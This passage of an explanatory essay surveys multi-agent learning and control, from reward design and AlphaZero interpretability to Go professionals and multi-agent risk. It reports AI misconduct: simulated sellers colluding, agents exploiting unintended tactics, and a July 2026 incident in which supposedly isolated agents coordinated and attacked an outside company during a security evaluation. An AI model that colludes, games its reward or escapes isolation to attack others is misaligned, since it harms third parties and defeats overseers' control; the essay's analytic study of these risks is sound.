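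Early progress within a run is a less reliable guide to what agents will learn later. Many of the concepts began to appear around training step 32,000 of a million, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. In hide-and-seek, box surfing appeared long after the designers thought the agents had run out of new strategies.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of learned behaviour that surprised the researchers involved. One concerns Libratus, a program that beat champion poker players in 2017 with very large bets that were not then part of top-level play. The collection shows that surprises occur in many kinds of system, but not how often, because nobody collected the training runs that went as expected.

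Designers can settle in advance what the environment allows. The simulated sellers in the pricing experiments could choose from only 15 prices, none much higher than the monopoly price, whatever they learned. The Generals.io agent can move from only one cell per turn. Limits like these hold for every possible policy, so designers don't have to predict which policy the agent will find. But the limits depend on the environment as people built it, including oversights like the one that made box surfing possible. When an agent has access to the internet, no one has designed its environment as a whole, and its limits are much harder to list.

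### Specifying acceptable means

A reward for winning does not specify how the agent should win. The Generals.io agent's reward treats two strategies as equally good if they win equally often, even if one relies on patient defence and the other on deception. Deception is welcome in a war game, but in a negotiation the same kind of reward would score a successful lie as highly as a successful honest offer.

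Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns rewards for reducing visible clutter, and so might hide things in the wrong cupboards. Competition can make this problem worse. If a tactic the designers dislike helps an agent win, an agent that avoids it will lose to one that uses it, and training will then favour the tactic on both sides.

The most direct remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. If the program makes a move impossible, the agent cannot learn to use it. However, people have to identify the harmful actions beforehand, and banning an action also prevents its harmless uses. A ban may also address only one of several weaknesses, as KataGo's extra rule about passing did.

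Designers can also change the reward. Shaped rewards like those for zero v3, which leave the best policy unchanged, can't rule out a tactic that policy uses. To rule it out, designers need a penalty that changes which policy is best, and they have to choose its size.

Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the agent loses 0.1 for each game in which it uses an unwanted tactic. Turning a loss into a win gains 2 points, so the agent still benefits from the tactic whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. A much larger penalty would discourage the tactic more reliably, but it might also teach the agent to avoid ordinary situations where the penalty could arise. The Pong agents that could only lose points learned to stop serving. When several agents are learning, a new reward for one also changes what the others learn, which makes its effects harder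 to foresee.

A third approach is to tie learning to human play, as piKL does with its penalty for departing from a model of human moves. Designers then don't have to list every unwanted tactic, because anything that people rarely do becomes less likely. The approach requires recordings of people, and it carries over their faults as well as their good habits. For example, people bluff in Diplomacy, and human sellers sometimes collude. The penalty also makes useful discoveries less likely. Under piKL's formula, a move with zero probability in the human model stays at zero however well it would work, so a strict version could exclude the strategies that surpass human ones.

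Only the first of these approaches gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the agent learns. The other two can influence behaviour that nobody has thought to prohibit, but they offer no certainty.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

People might be able to understand a strategy afterwards even if they can't foresee it. AlphaZero is a good test of this because it learned chess without human games, so any ideas in its network that human players also use must have come from the game itself.

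McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores such things as the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces. The team then tried to calculate each concept from AlphaZero's *activations*, the numbers that a layer of the network produces when it processes a position. Their tool was a *linear probe*:

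$$\hat{c} = w^{T} z^{l} + b$$

Here $z^l$ holds the 16,384 activations at layer $l$, and $\hat c$ is the estimate of the concept's value. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to as many as 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on the weights made the probe rely on few activations, which kept it too simple to work out complicated concepts by itself. For concepts with a continuous range of values, the team measured success on new positions with

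$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than the average value $\bar c$. As controls, the team fitted probes to the raw board position and to random numbers. These showed whether the network had made a concept easier to read, and whether a probe could fit anything at all.

The probes found many human concepts. From the tenth layer onwards, they estimated Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 once training had passed 64,000 steps. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, more accurately in later layers. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's possible replies before the search begins.

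The team also examined the positions where the probes' estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out to the end, so its evaluation function doesn't need to allow for them, but AlphaZero's network apparently does.

Other concepts, many of them involving pawns, had low or near-zero scores. AlphaZero may not use these concepts, or it may store them in a form that a simple probe can't read, so a failed probe doesn't show that a concept is absent. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations vary with a concept, and the network might be using something else that usually accompanies it.

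Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether concepts affect AlphaZero's moves by changing the activations directly. They represented a concept as a vector $v$ and moved the activations $z$ towards it:

$$\tilde z = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the change. The team tested the change on chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. Amplifying a theme's concept could help the network solve more puzzles with that theme, and the gain was largest for the concepts that the vectors captured most accurately. This result is better evidence than a probe alone would provide that the network uses what the vectors represent.

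### Teaching grandmasters

Probes look for ideas that people already have, so they can't reveal how AlphaZero differs from human players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that nobody had labelled. Their method had four steps:

1. Take the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search prefers in a position, and compare it with worse sequences from the same search.
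2. Find a vector $v$ with few non-zero entries for which $v^T z^+ \ge v^T z^-$ at every step, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the activations along the better and worse sequences. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.
3. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept. Keep the concept if this version then agrees with the stronger one more often in new positions.
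4. Keep the concept only if it is easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2 in every 100.

The team then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

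| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

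The results suggest that experts can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples. But with so few puzzles, the change in any one grandmaster's score could easily be luck, and the study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's answers may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think top players are less prone to this.

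The team kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar or useless, but some may have represented ideas too difficult to teach this way. The researchers also found the remaining concepts hard to put into words. A player who can find AlphaZero's move without being able to explain it still can't check the program's reasoning.

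### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been learning from programs on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game, comparing each move with KataGo's choice and scoring it by the difference in the estimated chance of winning.

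The quality of human Go moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the change, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the team's index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09, because new moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

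Several results suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game had departed from all previously recorded sequences by move 21. Players also responded better when their opponent had just left the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

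A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in professional Go explain the players' improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps with this problem. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites research in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

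KataGo's evaluations tend to favor players who adopt the style of such programs, even where that style is no better. Players' improvement is probably real, because KataGo is much stronger than people in normal games, but the exact size of the improvement is less certain.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Programs disrupted players' choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly, and the variety of openings has recently declined. Beheim focused on the popularity of the first few moves, while Shin and colleagues recorded when an entire sequence became new, so players could keep the usual first moves and still depart from old sequences soon afterwards.

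In these studies, people learned about Go, which is different from learning how a Go program fails. The professionals who improved with KataGo's help had not noticed its encirclement weakness.

### One readable part of the Generals.io agent

Learning from an agent's moves also works less well when the agent acts on guesses about things nobody can see. Straka and colleagues searched their Generals.io agent's network for signs of such guesses. The network is a transformer with 56 *attention heads*. Each head controls how much information it takes from each part of the input, which here was a three-by-three block of map cells.

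Most attention heads had no clear meaning to a human observer. Many also seemed to change function when the situation changed, for example when the agent first met an enemy unit. But one head focused on places where the enemy general was likely to be. The team compared the block this head attended to most with the general's true position in 2,048 self-play games.

| Stage of the game | On the right block | Within one block | Average distance in blocks |
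|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general still hidden | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |

A random guess would be exactly right 1.6% of the time and within one block 12% of the time. The middle row is the most interesting because the agent cannot see the general at that stage. In one game, the head's attention narrowed towards a more distant area as turns passed without an attack. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack was evidence of a more distant enemy, since one based nearby could already have arrived.

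The team picked out this head because it matched the general's position best of the 56, but the match is far too close to be explained by that selection alone. The researchers did not switch the head off or alter its output to see whether the agent's moves changed, and they point out that it remains unproven whether the agent uses the information. One readable head is useful to someone supervising the agent, but it leaves most of the decision unexplained.

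### Correcting agents that have stopped learning

Most of the game-playing agents, including those for Generals.io and Capture the Flag, had stopped learning before anyone tested them. Freezing an agent means that people use the same version that developers tested. It also makes the agent easier to correct, because developers can reproduce a failure, retrain the agent, compare the new version with the old one, and return to the old one if necessary. The correction may still fail, as KataGo's developers found when new attackers got past their defences.

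That is no longer true if the agent keeps learning in use. Its policy may have changed since its safety test, and other agents may respond to a correction in ways that undo it. In the pricing simulations, for example, colluding sellers that were matched with new partners soon regained most of their extra profits. The work on opponent shaping also suggests that others besides an agent's owner can influence what it learns.

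Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue for AI systems that do research with people instead of improving themselves, so that people have a chance to steer the work at every step. They cite supporters of learning from autonomous experience who concede that it "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene and mediate the agent's actions". They also claim that collaboration would be faster, but this is a position paper and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. They play down a drawback of human involvement. Self-play owes much of its power to millions of unwatched games, and people could review only a tiny fraction of them.

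### When many agents interact

Everything so far concerns control of a single agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that groups of agents bring further risks, even if each agent does what its owner wants. They describe three ways in which a group can fail:

- *Miscoordination*, when agents with the same goal fail to work together, like the two drivers who keep to different sides of the road.
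- *Conflict*, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the contest over apples in Gathering.
- *Collusion*, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as the simulated sellers did.

They argue that controlling each agent separately is not enough. Two agents may each serve their owner faithfully and still come into conflict because their owners do. An error that is tolerable in one system may spread and grow through a network of systems. A group of agents may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. The report lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including private information, competitive pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, and feedback between systems that adapt to one another.

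The games and market simulations provide examples of all three failures, so the argument doesn't depend on speculation alone. But the evidence is not fully independent, because Foerster, Leibo and Gleave, whose experiments supply some of the best examples, are among the argument's many contributors.

Later work extends the argument to language models that exchange messages. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines groups of agents that compete for shared resources, pass work along a chain or make collective decisions. It reports that these groups reproduced familiar failures of human groups without being told to, and that safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent this. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one participant feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents.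 Another comment described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a separate danger. These are opinions, but they help explain why such risks are hard to measure on their own.

The main objection is that simulated games are a poor guide to systems in use. A game has fixed rules, an exact reward and agents that may have trained together for millions of rounds. Companies usually give their agents vaguer goals, and people can change the rules or stop the system. Hammond and colleagues partly accepted this objection in early 2025. They described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses, and called for studies of how well simulations match real use. More recent experiments have not resolved the objection. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studies how a few committed agents can influence a larger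 group, but it used invented security scenarios in closed simulations, with no real users or live alerts.

This objection is strongest against claims about how often such failures will happen or how much harm they will do, because win rates and profits in a simulation cannot measure either. It is weaker against the claim that such failures can happen at all, and the German petrol prices suggest that something similar to the simulated collusion may occur in a real market. Vaguer goals do not clearly make control easier, either. In a game, designers can write down exactly what they want the agent to achieve, yet the agents still found means that the designers had not expected.

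### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated with one another during a security evaluation and attacked an outside company. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a report on the agents' behaviour.

The incident is relevant to multi-agent risk, but the agents' coordination does not show that they learned to coordinate from other agents. Language models could learn from human writing how to divide work and share information. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks could teach a model to use any available tool or channel, even if the model always trained alone. An agent can also respond to another agent's message without any change to its weights, because the message is part of its prompt.

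*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) separates risks that arise between one agent and its tools from those that arise when agents communicate, imitate and influence one another. Coordination among many agents belongs to the second group. But this distinction concerns how agents behave when they are running and does not address how they learned to coordinate during training.

To settle that question, researchers would need records like those from hide-and-seek, that show coordination developing as agents trained together. An ablation would be even better. Researchers would train one version of a model alone and another in groups, then place copies of each in the same situation. If only the group-trained version coordinated, learning from other agents would be the likely cause. Without such a comparison, the incident is evidence of what interacting agents can do, but the role of multi-agent training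 in it remains unknown.
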